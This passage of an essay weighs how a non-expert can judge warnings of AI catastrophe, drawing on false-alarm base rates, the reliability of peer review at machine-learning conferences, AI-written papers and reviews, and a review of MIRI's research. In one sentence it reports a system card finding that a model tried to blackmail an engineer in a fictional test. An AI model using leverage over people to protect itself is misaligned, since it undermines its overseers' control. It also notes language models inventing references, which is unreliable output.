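Reading failed proofs can even be useful. Lipton (2014) defends the practice, and Computational Complexity's *Has anything interesting ever come out of a claimed proof that P=NP* (2015) asks for examples. Woeginger's page has a good one. In the 1980s Ted Swart of the University of Guelph claimed to have shown that P equals NP, and Mihalis Yannakakis responded by proving an important theorem, which showed that Swart's approach could never work.

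No one has found a comparable quick test that would let a novice reject arguments about AI catastrophe. Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares's book object to different steps in its argument.

### Dismissals that failed

People who warn about AI have their own favorite examples. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A reactor was running in Chicago by 1942, and atomic bombs destroyed two cities in 1945.

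Yudkowsky's 2017 essay has two more examples, both of people who misjudged their own work. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, then flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, three years before he built the reactor in Chicago that sustained one.

People remember these dismissals because they were wrong. Many more physicists correctly dismissed perpetual motion machines, but people rarely talk about them. Szilard had a doctorate in physics, so his success is a poor argument for trusting people without one. All three examples are about whether a technology would arrive. They are a good reason to distrust an expert who says superintelligence is impossible, but they don't show that it would kill anyone.

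Dismissed warnings of harm are more relevant. Alexander's example is early 2020, when Covid-19 had escaped containment but was still mostly in China. He thinks a pandemic was obviously coming, yet the media kept calling the idea speculative, and the United States was unprepared when the virus arrived.

### Counting the false alarms

A list of memorable cases can support either side, so it would be better to count. In 2013 the European Environment Agency published an attempt to do so. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases in which somebody had accused regulators of overreacting. They classed a case as a false alarm only if regulators had taken action and later evidence gave at least 67 percent confidence that the suspected risk wasn't real. Few cases passed:

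| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 |
| Regulators never acted | 11 |
| The critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing the risk could create another one | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The real risks included acid rain, damage to the ozone layer and lung cancer from secondhand smoke. The four false alarms were the 1976 swine flu scare in the United States, warnings that the sweetener saccharin causes cancer, fears about irradiated food, and an expected return of a corn disease. Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are rare and that fear of them shouldn't stop people from taking precautions.

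That conclusion goes well beyond their data. Their cases came from writers who complained about overregulation, and most of the cases came from four publications. They counted accusations of false alarm, most of which turned out to be wrong or unproven. To find out how often warnings are false, they would have needed a list of warnings.

Their definition also excludes some obvious mistakes. Large studies found no link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, but this scare doesn't count as a false alarm because no regulator restricted the vaccine. The scare over Bendectin, the morning sickness drug in the *Daubert* case, doesn't count either. The four false alarms are under 5 percent of all 88 cases, but 12.5 percent (4 of 32) if they are compared only with the 28 real risks. If the 11 cases in which regulators never acted were all false alarms too, the rate would be 35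 percent (15 of 43). That assumption is too harsh, but it shows how much the rate depends on the definition.

Allan Mazur of Syracuse University started with warnings. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he took 31 public controversies about technology and health from 1948 to 1971 and checked what scientists later concluded. Eighteen warnings were valid and 13, or 42 percent, were not. Hansen and Tickner took many of their cases from Mazur's book, yet the two counts of false alarms differ widely.

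Mazur also looked for signs that could have helped people tell true warnings from false ones at the time. The amount of news coverage made no difference, but the source did. Warnings from ordinary research at recognized scientific institutions were true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners, which means officials and campaigners were right less than half the time. This counts against Yudkowsky, but it doesn't clearly favor Hinton, whose warnings come in interviews, not reports of experiments. Mazur's famous exception was Rachel Carson, who raised the alarm about the pesticide DDT in *Silent Spring*. She had some scientific training but was writing as a journalist and a citizen.

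### Clarke and Eddy's Cassandras

Richard Clarke advised three American presidents on counterterrorism, and they repeatedly failed to act on his warnings about al-Qaeda. In *Warnings* (2017), he and R. P. Eddy, who runs an intelligence firm, tried to work out how to recognize a Cassandra, someone who foresees a disaster and can't get anyone to listen.

The first part of the book tells the stories of eight people whose warnings went unheeded. According to Perlego, the book's Cassandras foresaw disasters including Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and the rise of ISIS. Clarke and Eddy derived a "Cassandra Coefficient" from such cases. By Warwick's summary, it covers the threat and how people receive it, the warner's expertise and personality, the resistance of critics, and how receptive the decision makers are.

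Much of this describes how good warnings get ignored, which also happens to bad ones. Clarke and Eddy chose their eight cases knowing that the warners had been right. To find out whether a trait marks a reliable warner, they would also have needed to study people who warned of disasters that never came. If seven of the eight vindicated warners and seven of eight mistaken ones were stubborn experts whom officials disliked, that description would have a likelihood ratio of 1.

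They then turned to people who were issuing warnings at the time and picked Yudkowsky for AI. In an essay promoting the book, they describe him as divisive and as fairly sure he will fail. The choice is striking because both are national security veterans, and Kirkus Reviews' *Warnings* sums up their book as a case for listening to "qualified experts". They evidently thought a self-taught person could be one. Bayesian Investor, in *Book review* (2018), found that they portrayed his concerns fairly well and had above-average skill at choosing warnings to investigate, but wasn't convinced they had explained how they chose. Their choice is therefore a modest endorsement from two experienced judges, and the coefficient adds little to it.

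### One warner in three reference classes

The counts above can all apply to Yudkowsky. He makes a spectacular claim about a very hard problem, like the people on Woeginger's list. Critics call his warning a false alarm, as they did with Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases. He is also at the center of a public controversy about a dangerous technology, like Mazur's warners. The last column of this table shows what happens if a novice starts from each base rate and then finds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, the value used earlier for approval by specialist referees:

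| Reference class | Proved right | Starting probability | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about P versus NP, from *The P-versus-NP page* | 0 of 116 | 2.6% at most | 10% at most |
| Alarms that critics called false, from Hansen and Tickner | 28 of 88 | 32% | 65% |
| Health controversies, from Resources | 18 of 31 | 58% | 85% |

The choice of reference class matters more than the evidence. Someone who starts from the P versus NP claims and finds favorable evidence will still think a warning much less likely to be right than someone who starts from the health controversies and finds none. Each side can pick the class that favors its view and still do the arithmetic correctly.

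Philosophers call this the reference class problem. One of them, Hans Reichenbach, advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. The narrowest useful class for Yudkowsky is people who have warned that superintelligence will kill everyone, and none of those cases has been resolved. Every broader class leaves out something important. A specialist can point to the error in a false proof, but a forecast may contain no such error. Mazur's valid warnings were about real health threats, some of them limited, so at best the 58 percent applies to the claim that AI is dangerous in some serious way, not to the claim that it will kill everyone.

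A novice can still learn something by trying several reference classes and comparing the results. Here they range from under 3 percent to 58 percent, too wide a range to justify either ignoring Yudkowsky or believing him. An opponent who quotes only one of these figures should explain why it is the right one.

### Ramanujan, Wegener and everybody else

People who defend outsiders often mention Srinivasa Ramanujan and Alfred Wegener. Ramanujan was a clerk in Madras with no degree when he mailed pages of theorems to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy in 1913. Hardy saw that they were extraordinary and brought him to England. Wegener, a meteorologist with a doctorate in astronomy, proposed in 1912 that continents move. Most geologists rejected the idea until more than thirty years after his death.

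These are the remembered cases from a large pool that nobody counted. Hardy presumably wasn't the only professor to get unsolicited mathematics, and historians don't write biographies of clerks whose theorems were wrong. Suppose 1,000 outsiders claim to have overturned a field and 5 are right. If people remember only those 5 a century later, the typical outsider will look like a genius, even though the success rate was 0.5 percent.

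Textbooks leave out most of the professors who were wrong, as they do most of the outsiders who were wrong. Ramanujan persuaded Hardy by sending work that Hardy could check, not by asking him to trust that outsiders are sometimes right.

The 0.5 percent is the probability that a typical outsider's novel claim is right. People often apply it to a particular claim without considering who else holds that claim. Knowing this can change the probability a great deal. Suppose leading scientists independently investigate the claims and come to share 4 of the 5 correct ones and 10 of the 995 wrong ones. Of the 14 claims they share, 4 are correct, or 29 percent, almost sixty times the original rate.

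Hinton and other prominent researchers share Yudkowsky's fear that AI could escape human control. Yudkowsky left school after eighth grade, but his believing the claim doesn't make it less likely. A novice who dismisses the danger because of his education is applying the base rate for claims that only outsiders make to a claim that experts share.

But the scientists mostly share only the weaker claim that AI might kill everyone. Someone can believe that and put the probability at 10 percent, while Yudkowsky puts it above 95. His near certainty has much less support from eminent scientists, so the low base rate for outsiders is a fairer guide to it. For their agreement to add weight, the scientists must also have reached their view independently, unlike the guru's followers in Goldman's example.

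### Surviving so far

Another argument for calm is that humanity has survived every danger it has met. The usual reply is that nobody observes their own extinction, so people will find a record of perfect survival whether they have been safe or just lucky. If the record is certain under both explanations, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the record does not favor either one.

This reply proves less than it seems to. Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets. Half are safe, with a 1 percent chance of extinction per century, and half are dangerous, with a 50 percent chance. After five centuries, people survive on about 475 of the safe planets and about 16 of the dangerous ones. Everyone alive sees a record of survival, yet 97 percent of the surviving planets are safe. Someone who knew only that their planet had survived would therefore have good reason to think it was safe. The philosopher John Leslie made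 the same point with a prisoner who faces a firing squad and finds that every shot has missed. The prisoner couldn't have observed being dead, but should still suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose.

Philosophers disagree about whether this works when there is only one planet to reason about, but the AI dispute doesn't depend on the answer. People survived the last ten thousand years without superintelligent machines, so their survival provides very little evidence about how dangerous such machines would be, just as a long life without flying provides little evidence about the safety of airplanes.

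The selection argument also doesn't apply to failed predictions of famine or worldwide computer failure. Plenty of people would have survived either disaster to record it, so when neither happened, the people who had predicted them were wrong, and a novice can count their errors.

### Always betting on the base rate

Most alarms about the end of the world are false, so someone who dismisses all of them will nearly always be right. Alexander's *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (2022) illustrates the problem with a security guard who stops checking noises at night because they are almost always the wind. He is right 99.9 percent of the time, but he is useless as a guard because he would also ignore a break-in.

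Suppose a burglar causes one of 1,000 noises. A guard who never looks, assuming every noise is harmless, is right 999 times. A second guard investigates and catches the burglar, but also calls the police 20 times over nothing, so he is right 980 times. The first guard has the better record even though he missed the only burglary. His Brier score would also be excellent, averaging 0.001 if he always gave burglary a zero chance. A pundit who has dismissed every scare for thirty years may have a similar record, but that doesn't show whether they have examined the current one.

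Alexander also worries about false confidence. A novice who begins by doubting a catastrophe may ask ten experts, hear that all ten doubt it, and become almost certain. If the experts were only applying the rule that catastrophes don't happen, their answers repeat the base rate and give the novice no new evidence. It helps to ask a confident skeptic what they would expect to see if the danger were real.

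The rule is popular because it mostly works, though, and a shop can't reasonably call the police every night. In his essay, Alexander explains why somebody has to check the noises, but not how the guard can tell which one is the burglar.

### Acting on a small probability

Some people think that whom to believe matters less than it seems, because even a small chance of catastrophe would justify action. Alexander says in his review that it is hard to get the chance of the full nightmare scenario within a decade below 5 to 10 percent. With more than 8 billion people alive, a measure that lowered the risk of extinction from 5 percent to 4 percent would save over 80 million lives on average. A novice could reject nearly all of Yudkowsky's distinctive views and still support that measure.

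The reasoning is ordinary in public health. A precaution is worth its price if

probability of disaster > cost of precaution ÷ loss it would prevent

In 1976 President Gerald Ford set aside 135 million dollars for vaccines against swine flu. Hansen and Tickner report that the 1957 flu pandemic had cost the United States about 7 billion dollars. If the vaccine could have prevented a loss of that size, it was worth buying as long as the probability of an epidemic was above about 2 percent (135 ÷ 7,000). The epidemic never came, but Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision was obviously wrong. This calculation leaves out the vaccine's side effects, though, and some of the 40 million people the government vaccinated died as a result.

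Alexander raises the main objection himself. Other people warn that sperm counts will soon be too low for natural conception, that the climate is about to enter a runaway cycle, that birth rates will end civilization, or that insect die-offs will destroy agriculture. Each group can say that outsiders have no right to be more than 90 percent sure it is wrong. A society that made drastic changes in response to all of them would do enormous damage, as happened with fears about population. Alexander answers that people need "practical wisdom" to tell which risks are serious, and he admits that this is unsatisfying. The novice still has to judge the particular case, which the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

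Another objection, which Yudkowsky named "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, applies only when the probability is tiny. In the example, a stranger demands five dollars and says he will otherwise use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people. If that number is large enough, multiplying it by any probability above zero can make paying seem worthwhile. Something is wrong with that reasoning, but few people would say the same about insuring a house against a 5 percent chance of fire. The objection would defeat an argument for banning AI because of a one-in-a-billion risk, but Yudkowsky, Alexander and most others who warn about AI don't argue that.

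The size of the precaution also matters. Requiring outside tests of powerful models is a small burden compared with the possible loss, so a novice who puts the risk at 2 percent could reasonably favor the requirement if the tests would help. A worldwide ban would also mean losing any medicines and wealth that superintelligent AI might have produced, and it would reduce the risk only if countries obeyed it. Someone who puts the risk at the same 2 percent but doubts that countries would comply could reasonably oppose the ban.

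## Does peer review identify good research in AI?

In its *Submission policies for ICLR 2027*, ICLR, a big machine-learning conference, gives several reasons for reviewing papers. One is to help people who, like the novice, can't judge the research themselves but have to make decisions that depend on it. Peer review can only help them if referees approve good papers much more often than bad ones. NeurIPS, another big conference, has run two experiments that provide evidence on whether they do.

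### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS received 1,678 submissions in 2014. Its program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, picked about a tenth of them at random and sent each one to two committees that worked separately. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, looked back at the results. By 2021 the conference was getting more than five times as many papers, and many researchers complained that reviewing had become a lottery. That year's chairs ran the experiment again on a larger scale, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*

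| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Chance that the second committee would reject a paper the first accepted | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Chance that the second committee would accept a paper the first rejected | 17.5% | 14.9% |

If NeurIPS had used different reviewers, about half of the papers it accepted would have been different. This is still a good deal better than random selection. In 2021 each committee accepted about 23 percent of its papers, so a second committee choosing at random would have rejected 77 percent of the first one's selections. The actual second committee rejected 51 percent. Random committees would have disagreed on 35 percent of all papers, and the real ones disagreed on 23 percent.

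Many of the disagreements were minor. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the people who had overseen the split decisions, 48 percent of the answers were that the paper was borderline. Other disagreements were more serious. Sometimes one committee found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed, and on 24 papers the committees were each unanimous but reached opposite decisions.

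Reviewing doesn't seem to have become much more or less consistent since then. In *The Review Lottery* (2026), Feilian Huang used the public scores of 36,113 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025 to simulate what a second committee would have decided. The simulated committees disagreed on 20 to 25 percent of papers, with no clear trend over the nine years. Compared with the 2021 experiment, Huang's method somewhat overstated reviewers' consistency, so the true rate of disagreement may be a little higher.

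### Rejecting weak papers and ranking strong ones

Two committees can agree and both be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that committees choosing papers by the length of their reference lists would agree perfectly. To get an outside measure of whether the reviewers had chosen well, they counted how often other researchers had cited each paper seven years later.

Among the 414 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2014, the correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together perfectly.) Cortes and Lawrence also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers and found a correlation of 0.22, which is weak but real. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. The most cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the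 accepted papers.

Citations are a crude measure because people cite papers for being useful, fashionable or wrong in an interesting way. Accepted papers also have fairly similar scores, which makes any correlation harder to see. But the 2021 experiment supports the same conclusion. The two committees nominated 29 and 25 papers for the conference's most prestigious slots, and only 3 papers were on both lists. Their disagreement about these nominations was 8 percent lower than chance would produce, compared with 35 percent lower for ordinary acceptance.

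A novice can therefore reasonably think that an accepted paper is probably better than a typical rejected one, but has much less reason to think that a paper with a prize or a prominent slot is better than the other accepted papers.

ICLR's organizers say that reviewers judge both whether a paper supports its claims and whether those claims are new and important. They call the first judgment mostly objective, though sometimes very laborious, and the second entirely subjective. The published decision combines the two, so a rejection doesn't mean that the reviewers found a mistake. The paper may be correct but not new or important enough. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that, after correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, about half of the variation in NeurIPS scores came from opinions particular to individual reviewers.

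### Research that never went to a referee

A large share of influential AI research first appears without peer review, and peer review can't help much with work that nobody submits to it. OpenAI published its GPT-2 report on its own website in February 2019. Its 2020 paper on scaling laws, which describes how language models improve with size, data and computing power, was a preprint. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), one of the most cited papers on the subject, was also a preprint. The GPT-4 technical report of March 2023 didn't give the model's size, so no referee could have checked much of it.

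AI companies also publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and the results of its safety tests. In its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that the model tried to blackmail an engineer in a fictional test scenario. Much of what the public knows about misbehaving AI comes from documents like this. Each company writes them about a product it sells, and usually only the company has the full data.

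Plenty of important work does go through peer review. The paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, appeared at NeurIPS in 2017, and the GPT-3 paper won an award there in 2020. The Chinese company DeepSeek posted its R1 report as a preprint in January 2025, and *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version that September.

People who argue about policy cite both preprints and peer-reviewed papers. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examined the research that companies, academics and others cited in public comments to regulators, and found that 41.9 percent of citations to research articles were to preprints. Different kinds of commenters cited preprints at similar rates. Of the 921 preprints they cited, 43.5 percent later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, and more of the recent ones probably will.

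A complete count of AI safety research would require deciding which blog posts are research. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviewed only peer-reviewed safety papers, and acknowledged that this left out preprints and the forums where some communities do much of their work. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) covers one branch of the subject, the security of AI agents. Of the 50 papers it selected, 10 had appeared in peer-reviewed venues, 3 were laboratory or project publications and 37 were still preprints. These papers weren't a random sample. Most were less than two years old, so the peer-reviewed share should rise.

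Someone who ignored all unreviewed work would therefore miss most of this research when it was new, but accepting all unreviewed work would also be a mistake. *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (2026) considered preprints because many landmark papers on language models might never go to a journal or conference. It found 78 preprints on its topic and used 3 of them.

### Olah and Radford

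Two respected researchers have shown their competence in other ways. Chris Olah, who never finished a university degree, co-founded Anthropic and helped create mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do. Alec Radford, who has no doctorate, was the lead author of OpenAI's first two GPT reports, in 2018 and 2019, neither of which went through peer review.

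Both men have published peer-reviewed papers, though. Radford's work on generating images appeared at ICLR in 2016. ICML, the third of the big machine-learning conferences, published his papers on CLIP, which matches pictures with text, and Whisper, which transcribes speech. Olah co-wrote an ICML paper in 2017 and several articles in Distill, a peer-reviewed online journal. He co-founded Distill and helped edit it, so those articles are weaker evidence than the ICML paper.

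Their reputations rest more on work that other people could use and test. Anyone can download Whisper, play it a recording and compare the transcript with what the speaker said. In August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the largest version of GPT-2, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University built their own version from the published description. Rebuilding the model tested OpenAI's report better than a referee could have by reading it. In the fall of 2023, Olah's team described a way to split a language model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. A separate group led by Hoagy Cunningham had posted similar results a few weeks earlier, and ICLR accepted its paper.

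Yudkowsky's defenders can fairly cite careers like Olah's and Radford's as evidence that AI researchers don't need doctorates. But these careers don't show that formal evidence doesn't matter, because Olah and Radford have a good deal of it, along with code and models that thousands of specialists have examined. Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares has produced anything comparable on language models.

Olah and Radford, like Ramanujan, are famous successes, so we can't tell from their careers how outsiders usually do. At ICLR's 2026 conference, about 20 percent of submissions had no author whom the conference considered qualified to review. It rejected a quarter of these without a full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the program committee. Reviewers weren't told who the authors were, so snobbery is unlikely to explain much of the gap. The organizers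 say that many papers in the group were still excellent. Most of these authors probably weren't self-taught, but the figures suggest that it's reasonable to expect moderately less of a newcomer's paper before reading it, but not to dismiss it automatically.

### Papers and reviews written by AI

A publication used to show at least that somebody had done a lot of work, but we can no longer safely assume that. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange et al., 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that thinks of ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. With the organizers' permission, the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI but not which ones. One of the three got scores of 6, 7 and 6, good enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned.

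This was a weak test, because the workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions, compared with 32 percent at the main conference, and the team had picked the three papers from a larger number of outputs. The team's own researchers thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference. The systems have since become more productive. *FARS* (2026) describes one whose developers obtained 282 expert reviews of 140 of its papers and found the work occasionally strong. Human experts rated the papers markedly lower than an automated reviewer did.

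That difference matters because AI now writes many of the reviews as well. Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, classified 15,899 of the ICLR 2026 reviews, or 21 percent, as entirely AI-generated, and found some use of AI in more than half. Pangram has an interest in finding a problem, but it also ran the software on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, and classified none as fully AI-generated.

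Some conferences are openly trying AI-written reviews, and AAAI has tested them alongside human ones. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), a position paper at ICML, argues that today's systems shouldn't write reviews at all. An AI reviewer might well catch mistakes that a tired human would miss. But if one of a paper's three reviewers pasted it into a chatbot, a novice who trusts the paper because three specialists examined it is mistaken and has no way of knowing.

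Peer reviewers sometimes miss invented references, which language models can produce and which a reviewer could catch by looking them up. According to Fortune (2026), the detection company GPTZero checked more than 4,000 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and found invented citations in at least 53, each of which had passed three or more reviewers. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) gives a higher estimate, that about one in twenty NeurIPS 2025 papers has at least two references that are probably invented, counting those with a badly wrong list of authors. Some award-winning papers also had likely fabrications.

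False references show that reviewers often don't check things that are easy to check. Russinovich and colleagues' software checked references for about four cents a paper in one large scan, and a novice can look up a few without knowing any machine learning. But a false reference doesn't make an experiment wrong, and usually fewer than 1 percent of references failed the test.

### arXiv's new rules

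Preprints have the same problem, and only arXiv's volunteer moderators screen them. arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (October 31, 2025) that its computer science section would accept review articles and position papers only after they had passed peer review elsewhere. 404 Media reported that arXiv was getting hundreds of review articles a month, and arXiv said that AI had made papers without new results fast and easy to write. The rule doesn't affect ordinary research papers, as The Decoder noted, and moderators had always been allowed to refuse review articles and position papers.

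The rule matters for warnings about AI because many of them are position papers. A paper that argues superintelligence would be dangerous, but reports no new research, now has to pass peer review before arXiv's computer science section will accept it. A recent position paper there is therefore better evidence than an old one, and referees have more power over which arguments people see.

*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) uses a mathematical model to explain how that could go wrong. Suppose an AI gets a question wrong, and a share *s* of all papers simply repeat its answer. Careful researchers write the rest and are right with probability *q*. Referees accept every paper that agrees with the AI but only a fraction *r* of those that disagree. Someone who counts the published papers will then find a majority for the right answer only if

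s < 1 − 1 ÷ (q × (1 + r))

If careful researchers are right 80 percent of the time and referees treat both sides equally (*r* = 1), the right answer wins as long as fewer than 37.5 percent of papers copy the AI's answer. If referees accept only half of the dissenting papers, the limit falls to about 17 percent. Nobody has measured how much referees penalize dissent from an AI's answer, so the calculation is a reason to keep an unrefereed archive, but it isn't evidence that the archive's rule has done harm.

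In July 2026 CERN Courier (2026) reported that authors who submit unchecked AI output, such as invented references, risk a year's suspension from arXiv. Then on October 1 arXiv limited every submitter to two new papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the limit a stopgap and gave the numbers behind it. The count for October comes from Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026):

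| Month | Submissions to arXiv |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026, the first month of the limit | 42,152 |

The limit affects only people who submit a lot, so it couldn't have stopped growth caused by more people submitting. Conferences have grown quickly too. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), NeurIPS accepted 1,898 papers in 2020 and 5,286 in 2025. ICLR has responded by limiting each author to 20 submissions for 2027, only one of which may have no qualified reviewer among its authors. A preprint, which was always weak evidence of quality, is now also weak evidence of effort.

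### What one acceptance is worth, and ten

Defenders of peer review can accept all of this and still say that novices should use it. A filter that makes many mistakes can still be very informative, and the alternative is often the kind of unfiltered forum post that Thorstad complained about. Beygelzimer and colleagues still said they found value in the process after measuring how noisy it was at their own conference. Good code is a real alternative to peer review because people can see whether it works, but they can't test a book's arguments about extinction by running them.

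The 2021 experiment makes it possible to estimate how much information an acceptance carries. Assume that a quarter of submissions are good by the standards the committees share, and that each committee independently accepts the same fraction of good papers and the same smaller fraction of the others. To match the results, those fractions have to be about 65.4 percent and 8.5 percent:

Papers that one committee accepts: 0.25 × 0.654 + 0.75 × 0.085 = 0.227

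Papers that both accept: 0.25 × 0.654² + 0.75 × 0.085² = 0.112

The likelihood ratio for an acceptance is then 65.4 ÷ 8.5, or about 7.7. An accepted paper has a 72 percent chance of being good, up from 25 percent, while a rejected one has an 11 percent chance. If the share of good submissions were between 10 and 35 percent, the ratio would be between about 6.5 and 12. The defenders are right to insist that acceptance is strong evidence about a paper.

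It is weaker evidence about the paper's author, because strong researchers write some bad papers and weak ones write some good papers. Suppose that a strong researcher's submissions do as well as papers another committee has already accepted, so that 49.4 percent succeed. Suppose that a weak researcher's do as well as papers another committee has rejected, so that 14.9 percent succeed. One acceptance then has a ratio of 49.4 ÷ 14.9, or 3.3, and one rejection has a ratio of 50.6 ÷ 85.1, or 0.59. An observer who starts out 20 percent sure that someone is a strong researcher should move as follows:

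| Record | Odds multiplied by | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 accepted out of 1 | 3.3 | 45% |
| 10 accepted out of 10 | 160,000 | over 99.9% |
| 10 accepted out of 20 | 890 | 99.5% |
| 10 accepted out of 30 | 4.9 | 55% |
| 10 accepted out of 40 | 0.03 | under 1% |

The last four people have identical publication lists because résumés leave out rejections. Ten acceptances are nearly conclusive if they came from ten or twenty attempts, but they count against someone who needed forty. Authors can also submit a rejected paper elsewhere, and a paper with a 14.9 percent chance each time has a 55 percent chance of being accepted within five tries.

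The calculation exaggerates the effect of ten papers because it treats every decision as independent. All ten may come from one laboratory whose director chose the problems and fixed the drafts. The calculation also uses figures from 2021, before AI could write a passable paper. Cortes and Lawrence advise being very wary of judging researchers by how many papers they have at top conferences, especially researchers early in their careers, whose short records depend heavily on luck.

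A novice can learn little from an empty record. By the same numbers, one rejection would lower the probability from 20 percent to 13. Someone who has never submitted anything to a machine-learning conference hasn't been rejected, so these figures give no reason to change the probability, although avoiding review may count against them for the reasons Anderson gave. The figures also concern only skill at machine-learning research. A NeurIPS committee can judge whether an experiment on a language model supports its conclusion, but the experiments behind these figures didn't measure how well anyone judges a forecast that AI will kill everyone. A novice therefore can't apply the ratio of 7.7 to that forecast, even when the person making it has many accepted papers.

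## What academics found when they reviewed MIRI's research

Outside experts have also read MIRI's research, which matters because figures for the average conference paper can't settle how good one institute's work is. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a funder that considered AI risk an outstanding cause, was deciding how much to give MIRI. It found the research hard to judge, so it asked for MIRI's most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months and had specialists assess them.

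This review is the closest anyone has come to directly testing whether the people behind *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are good at technical work, but it covers only one of them. Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, co-wrote three of the five results reviewed, while Yudkowsky wrote none of them.

### Five results and their reviewers

All five results belonged to agent foundations, a program to work out mathematically how an ideal reasoner would think and make decisions. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of how confident to be in a mathematical statement that nobody has proved or disproved.

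The exception was "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on computer-assisted proof. It concerns a program that may install a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is safe. The new version will have to check its own successor in the same way, so the program must be able to trust a proof checker much like its own. Gödel's incompleteness theorems make this difficult, because a consistent logical system powerful enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar's solution assumes that a series of extremely large infinite sets exists. A system that assumes n + 1 of these sets can trust proofs that rely on only n of them, which allows a long but finite chain of successors. They also wrote software that does this in HOL, a logic used for computer-checked proofs.

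"Inductive Coherence" gives a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that respects the logical connections between them. For instance, if two statements can't both be true, their probabilities should add up to no more than 1, even before anyone has proved or refuted either. "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" is about learning to predict the results of many computations when the answers take longer and longer to arrive. It presents a method that eventually predicts as well as the best forecaster in a given group, provided that forecaster's predictions are the best possible.

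Vadim Kosoy's unfinished draft "Optimal Predictors" was about estimating answers to problems that would take too long to compute exactly. MIRI hadn't yet written up the fifth result, logical induction, and asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential.

The outside reviewers were seven computer science professors and a graduate student, all anonymous. Open Philanthropy also used four technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Dario Amodei (who now runs Anthropic) and Chris Olah (who has no degree). Two advisers and at least one outside reviewer read each of the four papers. MIRI presented logical induction in person to Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who managed Open Philanthropy's AI grants, and only those two reviewed it.

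The outside reviewers judged whether each result was new, correct, significant and clearly explained. They also estimated how hard each result would be for someone else to produce. Open Philanthropy suggested answers ranging from a month's work for a graduate student to six months' work for one of the few people in the field who could do it. The advisers focused on whether the research would make AI safer, and Dewey spent about 100 hours on that question.

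The advisers took concerns about AI seriously. When MIRI (2016) announced the grant, it noted that all four had recently co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". But that paper takes a different approach from MIRI's, so the advisers may have been biased toward their own kind of research.

At Open Philanthropy's request, the sample favored work by newer staff, partly to avoid papers that Christiano had helped write. It also left out a game theory paper that Soares thought reviewers would find more impressive than Fallenstein and Kumar's. The test may therefore understate the quality of MIRI's best work.

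### From "about 20 people" to "a day or two"

The outside reviewer of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was impressed, calling it exceptionally well written and estimating that "about 20 people in the world" had the background to begin such a project immediately. But the reviewer pointed out that Fallenstein and Kumar hadn't tried their method on an actual program that updates itself, and didn't seem to have built all the machinery they would need for that.

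"Inductive Coherence" was less well received. One reviewer found it clearly written and apparently correct but couldn't see why anyone would want the properties it guaranteed. The method is also extremely slow. Its running time is double-exponential, growing roughly like 2^(2ⁿ), which is about 4 billion steps when n is 5 and 18 billion billion when n is 6. After glancing at two or three other MIRI papers, the same reviewer wrote, "These are smart guys, but they have no real computer science sensibilities", but warned that this should be taken with a huge grain of salt and was enthusiastic about the general area. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, replied that the existing theories of ideal reasoning can't be computed at all, so a very slow method was progress.

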